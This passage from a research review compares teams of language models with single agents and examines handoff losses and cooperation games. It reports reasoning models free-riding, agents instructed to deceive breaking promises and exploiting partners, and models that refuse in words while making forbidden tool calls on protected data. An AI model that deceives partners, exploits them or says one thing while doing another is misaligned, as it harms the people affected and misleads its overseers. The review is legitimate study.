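The financial work could be divided, with one agent reading company filings while others examined the news and the effect on operations. On PlanCraft, each step depended on the one before. A single agent made a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the item. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, which left less of the budget for the actual work. On PlanCraft, every team design did worse than the single agent.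 Across all tasks and team designs, using a team lowered performance by an average of 0.3% relative to a single agent.

Teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could complete about 45% of a task set. This was the paper's most robust statistical result, but the full statistical model explains only about 40% of the variation in performance, and two of the six task sets had only 20 tasks for each combination. If the pattern holds, teams will help less with today's tasks as models improve, and will be more useful for tasks that single models still usually fail.

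The budgets in this experiment were less equal than they appear. Kim and colleagues gave single agents and teams the same maximum number of iterations, and describe their total reasoning tokens as equal. But they also report that the orchestrated teams had almost the same success rate as single agents and less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens, which implies that the teams used about three times as many tokens. This probably gave the teams an advantage, which makes their losses more convincing and weakens the evidence from their large gain on financial analysis.

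Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also reviewed nine published studies, including both of these. Teams did not beat a single model given several attempts or a matched budget in 74% of comparisons, and they trailed it by 4.2 points on average. In 123 comparisons, a team beat one ordinary answer from a single model, but in 53 of these the team lost its lead when the model could answer repeatedly. These figures can't show how often teams fail in general, because the author chose the studies by hand and six of the nine were sceptical audits.

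Most of this evidence comes from tasks with a right answer. *CuriousTogether* (2026) divided each system's score by the tokens it used, and found that single agents were the most efficient at answering questions, while teams were the most efficient at writing stories and reducing stereotypes. Teams may therefore be better suited to some conversational work than to mathematics. However, score per token measures efficiency, so the system with the best ratio may not produce the best story.

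### Whether different models make different errors

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) helped make mixing models popular. In its method, several models answer a request, and models in the next layer read all the answers before writing their own. A mixture of open models scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of responses to instructions, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4 Omni.

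In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the benefit came from the variety of models. They collected one answer from each of six models and had one of the six combine the answers. This mixture scored 59.1% on the same test, while the best of the six models scored 53.1% alone. When they instead combined six answers from that best model in the same way, the score rose to 65.7%. Most of what had looked like a benefit of variety was therefore available from repeated attempts by one good model. The mixture had also included models that scored as low as 25.4%.

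Across about 70 mixtures, Li and colleagues found that more diverse answers did improve the result when quality stayed the same, but quality mattered more on all three tests. On mathematics, a typical increase in quality added 4.7 points and a typical increase in diversity added 2.8. A developer who replaces a strong model with a weaker but different one will usually lose more from the drop in quality than they gain from the added diversity.

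The same researchers then tested three small models, one specialized in general knowledge, one in code and one in mathematics. On questions drawn equally from the three subjects, the best mixture scored 60.0%, six answers from the best all-rounder scored 59.7%, and six answers from the right specialist for each subject scored 62.7%. The last method requires identifying each question's subject, as a good router would, so the result is better evidence for using subject specialists with a router than for asking every model every question.

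Models from different companies may also be less varied than they look. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the smaller group and 42% in the larger one. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. Models from the same company agreed more, but accurate models tended to share errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

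Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, since one wrong option is often more plausible than the rest, but it still weakens a vote. In the example with three models, suppose that on half the questions they all give the same answer, right or wrong, and on the other half their errors are independent. The vote then scores 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 78.4%, or 74.2%, which is half the gain that fully independent errors would bring. Accurate models are the most worth having in a team, but they also tend to have the most similar errors. Shared errors also weaken checking, because a model reviewing another's work is likely to accept a mistake it would have made itself.

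Lowering the overlap doesn't guarantee a better result. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi mixed answers from a Llama model and a Qwen model, the answers' correctness on individual questions became noticeably less correlated, but the accuracy of the vote rose by only 0.3 points. These studies mostly compare models of different makes, so they don't establish whether the errors of a conversational model and a reasoning model built on the same base vary more than those of two attempts by either one.

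### Whether different models suit different roles

*X-MAS* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing the types themselves. It compared 27 models in five roles: answering, revising an answer, combining several answers, planning a team's work and judging whether an answer is right. No model was best in every role and subject. For example, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights revised code slightly better than one with 72 billion.

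The researchers then built teams from a conversational model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and a reasoning model, a 32-billion-weight Qwen distilled from R1. They compared teams that used only one of these models with teams that gave each role to whichever model had suited it better. The table shows results on the 2024 AIME mathematics exam for four team designs:

| Team design | Conversational model only (%) | Reasoning model only (%) | Both models (%) |
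|---|---|---|---|
| AgentVerse | 20.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 |
| LLM-Debate | 16.7 | 26.7 | 56.7 |
| DyLAN | 20.0 | 40.0 | 63.3 |
| X-MAS-Proto | 23.3 | 0.0 | 70.0 |

The mixed teams won every time, by wide margins. But the paper's main tables compare teams only with other teams, without equalising their computation. DeepSeek had reported 72.6% on this exam for the same reasoning model working alone, though under different settings. The mixed team's 70.0% may therefore reflect a good model regaining performance it had lost in a bad arrangement, more than a benefit from combining two types.

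The scores of zero also look like formatting failures. In AgentVerse the reasoning model got only 11.7% on programming, but in LLM-Debate the same model got 79.1%. AgentVerse requires some of its agents to write lists in a fixed format. *MASLab* (2025) found that formatting caused more than half of AgentVerse's failures on two tests when it ran on another Qwen model. Adding a conversational model may have helped largely because it followed the format correctly. That is a real difference in ability, but developers can also remove the problem with software that tolerates formatting errors or with a little more training. Formatting is a weaker explanation for the LLM-Debate result, where the mixed team got 17 of the 30 exam problems right and the reasoning model's team got 8.

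In teams made up only of conversational models, choosing a suitable model for each role raised the average score by about 2 to 6 points over the best single-model team. When Ye and colleagues instead assigned models arbitrarily in five different ways, three of the teams did slightly better than the best single-model team, one did slightly worse, and one scored only 24.8% on a mathematics test where the carefully chosen team scored about 90%.

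Kim and colleagues at Google also tested teams in which one model, the orchestrator, plans and directs the work of others. On BrowseComp-Plus, they combined a stronger and a weaker model from the same company. For all three companies, a weak orchestrator with strong workers did better than a strong orchestrator with weak workers. With Anthropic's models, the weak orchestrator and strong workers scored 42%, compared with 32% for the all-strong team. A mixed team with an orchestrator beating an all-strong team seems to have been an exception. Across 13 mixed teams, those with an orchestrator scored 12.6 points lower on average than comparable teams of strong models, while those in which the agents debated as equals scored 2.0 points higher.

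These pairings suggest that a company with a limited budget should spend it on the models doing the work, as NVIDIA did when it trained a small orchestrator to direct GPT-5. They varied the models' strength but not their type, so they don't show that a reasoning model plans better than a conversational one.

A team's organisation can matter as much as its members. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (Orogat, Rostam and Mansour, 2026) kept the model fixed and varied the software around it. Requiring the model to write plans in a rigid format lowered accuracy by up to 32 points, because of formatting failures rather than poor reasoning. In large groups, a communication structure that didn't suit the task reduced successful coordination from over 90% to under 30%. In one example, the task of planning a four-day trip on a $500 budget was divided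 among a planner and agents for flights, hotels and the budget. With the steps fixed in advance, the team needed four model calls and 138 tokens of input. When the agents delegated to one another, it needed seven calls and 2,677 tokens. If two teams use different models and different software, a difference in their results may therefore come from the software.

So far, researchers have tested the parts of the question separately. Ye and colleagues mixed a conversational model with a reasoning model without equalising the computation. Tran and Kiela did equalise it, but they used copies of one model. The 2026 papers also mainly used older or smaller models, such as Gemini 2.5 and an 8-billion-weight Llama, so they provide little direct evidence about teams of today's leading models. The very small lead of Sakana AI's more recent Fugu fits the pattern that teams gain less as single models improve.

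### What a handoff loses

A team of models may gain from its members' different abilities, but it has to pass work between them. Suppose someone asks a conversational model to plan a four-day trip to Lisbon for two people for £900 in total, and mentions that they can't face an early flight. Answering the request takes three handoffs. The conversational model writes a brief for a reasoning model. The reasoning model makes a plan and sends a list of searches to a tool-using model, which returns fares and rooms to the conversational model for the reply.

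At each handoff, the sending model chooses what to include. The brief might omit the user's remark about early flights because it sounded like small talk, or change "£900 in all" to "£900 each". The tool-using model then finds a cheap 6 a.m. flight and correctly reports success, because its instructions didn't rule out early departures. Only the conversational model has seen the original request, and it will catch the mistake only if it checks the plan against that request. Otherwise the user will discover the mistake, perhaps after paying.

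If each handoff keeps a constraint 95% of the time, and nothing restores one that has been lost, the constraint survives all three with probability

0.95³ ≈ 0.86

So roughly one user in seven gets a plan that ignores the remark about flights. If the request has three such constraints and the losses are independent, all of them survive only 0.95⁹, or 63%, of the time. Checking once at the end can help more than improving every handoff. Raising each handoff to 98% would preserve a single constraint 94% of the time. Leaving the handoffs at 95% and adding a final check against the original request that catches four out of five losses would preserve it 97% of the time.

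Forwarding the whole conversation, as Thinking Machines does with its background model, prevents omissions at that step. It also uses more tokens, and the receiving model can still overlook a detail in a long text. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) lists four ways a handoff can go wrong, taken from earlier work: a data gap, referential drift, signal corruption and a capability gap. In the Lisbon case, these might be a missing remark about flights, confusion over which hotel "the second one" means, a budget that has changed, and a booking request sent to a model that can only search. Sending the full conversation would supply the missing remark, but the model would still be unable to book.

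Sajjadi Mohammadabadi measured how much information agents fail to share. Five copies of a small model had to choose among four candidates. All of them saw four facts that favoured a wrong candidate, and each also saw two of six further facts that favoured the right one. A single copy that saw all the facts chose correctly 92.5% of the time. The five that had to pool their facts by debating chose correctly 18.2% of the time, worse than the 25% expected from guessing. In 94% of cases, at least one agent failed to mention one or both of its further facts. Once four agents had named the wrong candidate, a fifth that agreed with them changed its mind only 4.4% of the time. Larger models would probably share more, but the experiment shows that agents can lose information by not mentioning it, even when the channel between them works perfectly.

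When agents work in sequence, the later ones often fail to notice gaps in the earlier ones' work. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that worked this way to estimate the probability of an event. The later agents gave a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. A weak finding can look more settled with each message, because the next agent receives the conclusion but not the search behind it.

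### Observed failures, and whether later systems reduced them

The best-known catalogue of such problems is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Cemri, Pan and colleagues. They read more than 200 records of teams at work in seven software frameworks and identified 14 kinds of failure. According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), 41.8% of the failures came from how people had specified the task or the roles, 36.9% from misalignment between agents (such as ignoring another's input or withholding information), and 21.3% from poor checking of the result. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that the collection later grew to 1,642 records.

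Using different types of model would not by itself fix the largest group of failures, since a specialist can misread a vague assignment as easily as a general model can. It might make misalignment between agents worse, because models with different training may interpret the same instruction differently. The catalogue can't be used to check this, as it doesn't compare mixed teams with uniform ones. Handoffs are even harder when the agents have different owners. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that act for different people and hold private information, and describes additional failures that can't occur when all the agents share a workspace.

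Some designs reduce these errors. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, single agents overlooked information established earlier in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases. An orchestrator that reviewed its workers' results reduced this to 8.3%, and misunderstandings between agents occurred in 1.8% of cases. When the workers could also talk to one another, misunderstandings rose to 12.4%. A reviewer with access to everything seems to help, but more communication between agents gives them more chances to misread one another.

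It is much less clear whether newer systems as a whole fail less often. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same catalogue to a later system that investigates faults, and found that misalignment between agents accounted for 32.3% of failures, compared with 36.9% in the original study. The tasks were different, so the two figures don't establish a trend. They also don't measure how often the systems failed. If a system used to fail on 60 tasks in 100 and now fails on 20, misalignment could account for the same share of failures both times while occurring a third as often. Measuring progress would require running old and new systems on the same tasks.

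Cemri and colleagues doubted that better models would be enough. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their conclusion that even organisations of sophisticated individuals can fail badly if their structure is flawed. A stronger model can write a fuller brief and is more likely to ask about anything that seems missing, but it still can't follow an instruction it never received and has no reason to suspect exists.

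## Whether reasoning and conversational models cooperate with each other

A handoff can fail even when every model is working towards the same result. When models serve different owners, a model may also do better for its owner by withholding something from the others, so a more skilful model can be a worse partner. A traveller's agent and a hotel's agent both gain if they agree on a room, but a lower price benefits the traveller at the hotel's expense. If reasoning models tend to exploit conversational ones, mixing the two types carries a risk that accuracy tests would not measure.

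### The public goods game

Economists study this kind of conflict with the public goods game. Four players hold 100 points each, and each decides, without knowing the others' choices, whether to keep the points or put them into a common pool. The organiser multiplies the pool by 1.6 and splits it equally among all four, including any who gave nothing. If everyone gives, the pool of 400 becomes 640 and each player ends with 160. If nobody gives, each still has 100. If two give and two keep, the pool of 200 becomes 320 and each player gets 80, so the givers end with 80 and the keepers with 180.

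In general, a player who starts with *e* points and gives *c* of them ends with

(*e* − *c*) + α × *C* ÷ *N*

where *C* is the total that all the players give, α is the multiplier and *N* is the number of players. Each point given returns only α ÷ *N* points to the giver, or 0.4 in this example. Giving 100 points therefore costs a player 60, whatever the others do, and brings the other three 40 each. A player who keeps the points and still collects a share of the pool is a free-rider.

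The prisoner's dilemma is the same problem with two players. Each does better by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate.

### Reasoning models give less

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from four companies. In their public goods game the pool doubled, so giving left a player 50 points worse off instead of 60. In their prisoner's dilemma, a player could keep 100 points or give them to a partner, who received 200. Li and Shirado labeled the choices Option A and Option B, set no goal, and told the models that everything else, including trust and future interaction, was uncertain. Each model made each decision 100 times.

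| Models (without reasoning / with reasoning) | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma (%) | Gave in the public goods game (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 |

In every pair, the reasoning version cooperated less, but the size of the gap varied widely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet uses the same weights in both modes, and its cooperation rate fell by only a few percentage points with reasoning on. DeepSeek's V3 mostly kept its points even without reasoning. When the reasoning models could give a partner any part of their 100 points, they still gave between 28 and 42 on average, although keeping everything would have earned them more.

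Li and Shirado also prompted GPT-4o itself to reason through a set number of steps before deciding. It cooperated in 96% of trials with no extra steps and in 33% with 15 steps. Since the weights were the same, the written reasoning must have caused this drop.

The researchers then put GPT-4o and o1 in the same groups of four for ten rounds, without telling them how many rounds there would be. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o gave about 95% of the time at first and o1 about 20%. GPT-4o gave less as the rounds went on and o1 gave more, until the group gave less than half the time. Within mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it shared in a pool it had added little to. But groups with more o1 players earned less. All-GPT-4o groups earned an average of 3,932 points, compared with 740 for all-o1 groups. An owner who uses a model that free-rides therefore gains, as long as the other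 owners don't do the same.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found a similar difference in a longer game. Seven agents played for 15 rounds. Each received 20 tokens a round to give or keep, and the tokens given were multiplied by 1.6. Before giving, each agent chose between a group without sanctions and one whose members could pay to reward or punish each other. The prompts explained the rules and recent history, set no goal, and required a reason for each decision.

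The four conversational models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B) gave between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average. None gave 5 or fewer, the study's threshold for free-riding, in any decision. o1-mini free-rode in 69% of its decisions and o1-preview in 51%. o3-mini fits the pattern less well, because it free-rode in 7% of decisions at low reasoning effort, none at medium and 30% at high. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from a single run each, so they are much less reliable than the others, which average five runs.

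In this game, each agent would have earned 52 tokens a round if everyone had cooperated fully, and 40 if nobody had given anything. GPT-4o's groups averaged 48.1 tokens and o1-mini's averaged 39.8, so o1-mini's selfish play left it no better off than if nobody had given anything.

### How step-by-step reasoning could lead to free-riding

Both papers suggest that working through the game leads a model to the move that is best for itself. In the game with a multiplier of 1.6, if the other three players give, a model ends with 160 points if it gives and 220 if it keeps. If none of the others gives, it ends with 40 or 100. Keeping is 60 points better in every case, and a model that compares the cases one at a time will find this. To find the argument for giving, it has to compare the result when all four give with the result when all four keep. o1-mini's stated reasons fit this account. In one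 round it wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff".

But a model can't decide to keep its points from arithmetic alone, because a player who cared about the group's total could do the same calculation and give. Li and Shirado's prompt did not ask for the highest score. In one trial, GPT-4o supplied a selfish goal itself and then reasoned correctly from it. The last of the five steps it wrote for itself was to ensure its own self-interest.

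Li and Shirado's tentative explanation is that training on human feedback makes models generous by default, while reasoning techniques come partly from programs built to win at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. The first claim is plausible, but the second is unconvincing for a model such as R1, which was trained on problems with checkable answers and no opponent. Such training may instead teach a model to look for the one right answer, and the textbook answer in a single round of the public goods game is to keep the points.

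Other experiments suggest that reasoning makes models follow the payoffs more closely, whatever behaviour those payoffs reward. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested 12 open models on the ultimatum game, in which one player offers a share of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. A rejection normally leaves both with nothing, but Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that rejecting an offer gave the second player 40 points, which makes it sensible to refuse anything lower. Only a small model distilled from R1, the one reasoning model in the test, correctly set the lowest offer it would accept. Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode off, accepted offers of 10 points every time, although rejecting them would have given it 40.

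de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, used a game in which cooperating is always the better choice for the player. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o cooperated only about 60% of the time, sometimes because they were trying to match a partner who had defected. Three newer models that can reason, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, cooperated every time. If reasoning simply made models greedy or suspicious, they would not have done so.

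### Testing other explanations

The prompt can matter more than reasoning does. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and public goods. In single-round play the recent models nearly always defected, including Gemini 3 Flash with its reasoning turned off. Only GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time, and even it usually kept its points in the public goods game. So a modern model given a selfish goal doesn't need to reason at length to act on it. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models on reasoning examples. If so, conversational models may have learned to behave like reasoning models.

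Changes that should make no difference also affect the results. Bin Tareaf found that listing the two actions in the opposite order reduced Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that multiplying all the payoffs by the same number changes how often models cooperate, although it leaves the best move unchanged. Researchers who test only one version of a prompt can therefore easily mistake an effect of the prompt for a trait of the model.

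Who made a model may also explain differences in cooperation. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, ten of which measured cooperation over repeated rounds. Average cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Turning on thinking made almost no difference for Claude Haiku 4.5 (from 39.8% to 39.3%) or Gemini 2.5 Flash (from 28.5% to 26.5%). DeepSeek's R1 cooperated slightly more than V3 (36.6% compared with 31.0%), the opposite of what Li and Shirado found for the same pair.

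Affonso concludes that a model's maker predicts its cooperation better than its reasoning ability does. The gap between makers is probably smaller than the reported range suggests, because the models did not all face the same opponents. Claude Opus 4.6 played only against fixed strategies, many of which reward cooperation, while GPT-5 Nano also played against other models. The maker is also a poor guide to how cooperative its next model will be, because cooperation varied widely between models from the same company. Among models tested under the same design, it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

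The results for Gemini 2.0 Flash also show why comparisons between studies need caution. It cooperated in almost every trial of Li and Shirado's single-round games, but in only 8.3% of rounds in Affonso's repeated games. The games, opponents and wording all differed, and any of these could explain the gap.

Models may also recognise a famous game and repeat what people have written about it. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) describes larger models that cooperated 100% of the time, or close to it, when the options were labelled "Cooperate" and "Defect". When the researchers renamed the options "Circle" and "Square" but kept the payoffs, the same models played a noisy mixture of both. Li and Shirado used neutral labels, so the labels can't explain their results, but a model could still have recognised the game from its structure.

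None of these alternatives fully explains the effect of reasoning, because it also appears in other experiments that kept the weights fixed. Asking Qwen3-8B to think step by step cut its cooperation by 99 points in Bin Tareaf's test. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports a fall of 93 points for Llama-3.3-70B in a trust game, in which a player hands over points and relies on a partner to share the proceeds. Yet in simpler games, highly capable models, including Llama-3.3-70B, often cooperated every time, with or without written reasoning. The effect of reasoning on cooperation therefore varies between games, so it can't be a fixed trait of reasoning models.

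### When cooperation pays

If reasoning models follow the payoffs, they should cooperate when the rules make cooperation worthwhile. The simplest way to do this is to repeat the game. In Tewolde and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 2 points each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator earns 3. After every round there is an 80% chance of another, so a game lasts five rounds on average. Suppose the partner cooperates until the first defection and then always defects. A player who always cooperates can expect 5 × 2 = 10 points. A player who always defects can expect only 7, with 3 from the first round and 1 from each of the four that follow on average, so a selfish player who calculates correctly should cooperate.

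Tewolde and colleagues compared repetition with three other arrangements. They measured the average result on a scale where 0% is what players earn if everyone defects and 100% is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | How it works | Average result (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | One round with no further rules | 7 |
| Reputation | New partners each round, with records of past play | 23 to 32 |
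| Repetition | The same partner for many rounds | 59 |
| Mediator | Players may let a third party with a published plan choose for them | 70 |
| Contract | Players agree on payments that depend on what each one does | 80 |

In theory each arrangement can sustain full cooperation, but the models were poor at using reputations. They cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record. In a simulation where owners switched to whichever models earned the most, repetition, mediators and contracts brought the result to at least 99%, while without any arrangement it fell to 2%. The rules mattered far more than whether reasoning was on, since Gemini 3 Flash earned about as much with it off as with it on under most of the arrangements.

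The experiments by de Melo and colleagues are the clearest evidence against the findings of the 2025 papers. The models played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a scripted partner, after learning whether its reputation was good, bad or unknown. The newer, reasoning models cooperated in 52% to 57% of rounds, compared with 43% for GPT-4o and 57% for Claude 3.5. The reasoning models cooperated 91% of the time with a generous partner and 18% with an exploitative one. The researchers note that the two generations also differ in size, data and safety training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The scripted partners also could not adapt to the models, as a real negotiator would.

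Even so, the reasoning models differed from one another in the last round, when the partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated with every generous partner, and GPT-5.2 defected against every one. Gemini 3 always cooperated with generous partners that had a good reputation, and sometimes with those that didn't. Models without extended thinking can also defect at the end. GPT-4.1, one such model, cooperated in 47% of ninth rounds but only 1.5% of tenth rounds in Affonso's games. An opponent that knows which model it faces could defect one round earlier.

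Letting models send messages helps honest players, but it can also help deceptive ones. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) gave copies of the model Gemma 3 12B neutral, benevolent or deceptive instructions. In the prisoner's dilemma, a random error reversed one move in ten. After both players had defected, neutral players returned to cooperation 22% of the time when they could explain themselves, compared with 9% when they could not send messages. Deceptive players broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, and their partners could punish them by defecting too.

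In a four-player public goods game, one deceptive player joined three benevolent ones, and nobody could exclude it from the shared benefit. The deceptive player earned 3.76 points a round when players could not send messages and 7.13 when they could, while each benevolent player's earnings fell from 2.14 to 1.38. All the players ran on the same weights, so instructions alone were enough to make one copy exploit the others.

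*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) reports that models cooperate more with each other when their internal representations are similar, in games including a five-round public goods game. If so, a conversational model and a reasoning model built on the same base might cooperate more than two models built on different bases, but this would need to be tested separately.

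### Bargaining between unequal models

An agreement can still be unfair to one side. Suppose the Lisbon hotel would accept £80 a night and the traveller would pay up to £120. Any price in between benefits both sides, and their combined gain is £40 a night. At £85 the traveller gets £35 of that gain, and at £115 only £5. If the traveller's agent agrees to £130, the traveller loses £10 a night, but the deal would still count as a success in a simple tally of agreements.

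*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) tests negotiation over real consumer products, with one model as the buyer's agent and another as the seller's. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source environment from Microsoft, simulates a market in which customers' agents search for businesses, make enquiries, negotiate and pay. It measures the gains from trade and how easily other agents can manipulate the models. In both designs, agents find partners or exchange offers in ordinary language, neither of which is part of a choice between Option A and Option B.

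*CoopEval* shows how much stronger models can gain at the expense of weaker ones. On a scale where 0% is the payoff from universal defection and 100% is the payoff from universal cooperation, GPT-4o averaged −13% without any added rules, while GPT-5.2 averaged 14%. Contracts, in which the models proposed payments and voted on them, raised every model's average but left large differences between owners. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning then averaged 114%, compared with 45% for GPT-4o and 56% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though Claude's result varied widely between games. Tewolde and colleagues found that Claude was sometimes too generous, which lowered its score until less cooperative models became rarer.

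Cooperative models don't necessarily bargain badly. In Affonso's negotiation games, models playing one another demanded 32% to 51% of the amount at stake, and their demands bore no relation to how often they cooperated elsewhere. A buyer's choice of model can also determine which sellers do well. Affonso cites an experiment with shopping agents in which one fitness tracker won 45% of purchases when Claude Sonnet 4 was buying and 6% when GPT-5.1 was. That difference could matter more to a seller than any discount its own agent negotiated.

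### From games to deployed systems

Most deployed multi-model systems have one owner and one goal. When an orchestrator asks another model to search for fares, neither is scored separately, so neither would gain by free-riding. Sakana AI's Conductor, for example, was trained on whether the final answer was right, so it was not rewarded for favouring any particular model. Such systems fail mainly because assignments are vague or information gets lost.

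Models that share a goal can still behave strategically, however. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes tasks in which agents could help each other without losing anything themselves. o3 nevertheless wrote about "leverage" and its "bargaining position", and both o3 and GPT-5-mini began to use the language of trade, although the task involved no market or money. GPT-4.1-mini rarely reasoned this way but still did poorly, because it lacked the skill to do the task. Incentives can't explain o3's behaviour, since it gained nothing by withholding help, but a model may carry bargaining habits into work that doesn't call for them.

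An owner can also create a public goods problem by accident if it scores each agent only on its own part of a job and the agents have a limited number of searches between them. An agent can then improve its score by using more than its share. Scoring the finished job removes that incentive, but makes it harder to tell which agent did the useful work.

The games are most relevant to agents with different owners, such as buyers and sellers, but they are weak predictors even there, because the points are worth nothing and some models notice that the situation is artificial. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) reports that models, particularly GLM 5.3, sometimes write that someone may be testing them. GLM 5.3 also evidently changed its behaviour because of a fact about its partner that its written reasoning did not clearly mention. The reasons o1-mini gave for keeping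 its tokens may also be incomplete.

Li and Shirado's mixed groups remain the most direct test of a conversational model playing with a reasoning one, but both models date from 2024. Leading companies now mostly combine conversation and extended reasoning in one model, so a negotiation today is more likely to involve two general models with different instructions. Judging by these games, each side's goal and the rules of the exchange will usually affect the outcome more than whether one model reasons at length. A traveller whose model negotiates with a hotel's can't choose the hotel's model, but can have ordinary software reject any price above £120.

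## Whether safe behaviour learned in conversation carries over to action

In the cooperation games, models changed their behaviour with the wording of the prompt and the rules of the exchange. Safe behaviour may also depend on the setting. A model that refuses in a chat to help someone look through a stranger's medical records might still open them when it has access to a hospital database. If so, a developer can't assume that a tool-using model built from a safe conversational model will also be safe. Each type would need its own safety training and tests.

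### Reasons to expect transfer and to doubt it

The main reason to expect transfer is that a general model uses the same weights to talk and to act. Its pretraining text already includes a great deal about theft, fraud and privacy, so safety training only has to make the model act on these ideas. Training also tends to affect more than its examples cover. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could follow instructions about code, and sometimes instructions in other languages, although both were very rare in its fine-tuning data. Unwanted effects also spread. For example, training models for warmth made them less accurate.

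However, a model can learn to write refusals in chat without learning to hold back a harmful function call. Training for tool use usually rewards completed tasks, so a model that stops because the next step would hurt someone scores the same as one that fails, unless the developer has written tasks in which stopping is the right answer.

In a chat, the harmful part of a request is usually in the user's message, but in a long task the user may ask for something legitimate. The model may then reach an obstacle dozens of steps later that it could get past by doing something harmful.

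### Refusals in chat and with tools

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on harmful requests in matching versions, with and without tools. The requests concerned finance, healthcare, education and law, and the tools could, for example, retrieve a patient's record or change a student's grade. A tool call counted as unsafe if it broke one of 20 fixed rules, such as one against omitting a required approval. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's overall rates.

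| Model | Refused in chat (%) | Unsafe call with tools, if refused in chat (%) | Unsafe call with tools, if not refused in chat (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75 | 52 | 62 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76 | 23 | 48 |
| Command R 7B | 67 | 10 | 14 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63 | 13 | 24 |
| Mistral-7B | 44 | 29 | 41 |

Some of the safety training carries over, since every model was less likely to make an unsafe call on a request it had refused in chat than on one it hadn't. Llama was half as likely to do so, but Qwen was only slightly less likely. Both models refuse about three quarters of harmful requests in chat, so a buyer could not predict this difference from their refusal rates alone. Command R's low figures are less reassuring than they look, because although it called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, every one of those calls was unsafe.

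The requests in the tool versions named specific tools and those in the chat versions didn't, so part of the gap may come from the wording. Adding safety reminders to the developer's instructions narrowed the gap from 25% to 3% for Gemma and from 63% to 39% for Qwen. Evidently, these models could recognise some harmful requests that they failed to refuse without a reminder.

Gupta and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity. Earlier research had linked refusal in chat to a single pattern of this activity, which is stronger for harmful requests. In four of the five models, the pattern was weaker when tools were available. In all five, its strength helped predict unsafe calls. When a run with an unsafe call was compared with a run without one, the pattern was weaker in the unsafe run 76% to 86% of the time. But restoring the pattern to its strength in chat prevented only 13%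 to 34% of unsafe calls in four models, though it prevented 90% in Gemma. Most of these calls were prevented because the model stopped using tools at all, and at least 80% of the calls it still made were unsafe. What these models learned in conversation seems to have more effect on whether they act than on which action they choose.

A model can even refuse a request in words and carry it out in the same run. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six leading models of early 2026 on requests for protected data, many of them worded to get round the models' safety training. When the developer's instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in words in 266 runs, and in 211 of these (79%) it also made a forbidden tool call. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7%. With safety reminders in the instructions, the rate ranged from 1% for Claude to 31% for DeepSeek V3.2. The researchers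 checked only the last message for a refusal, and it came after the tool calls, so some models may have opened the records and only then refused to share them. That would still be a privacy breach, but the models' words and actions would contradict each other less.

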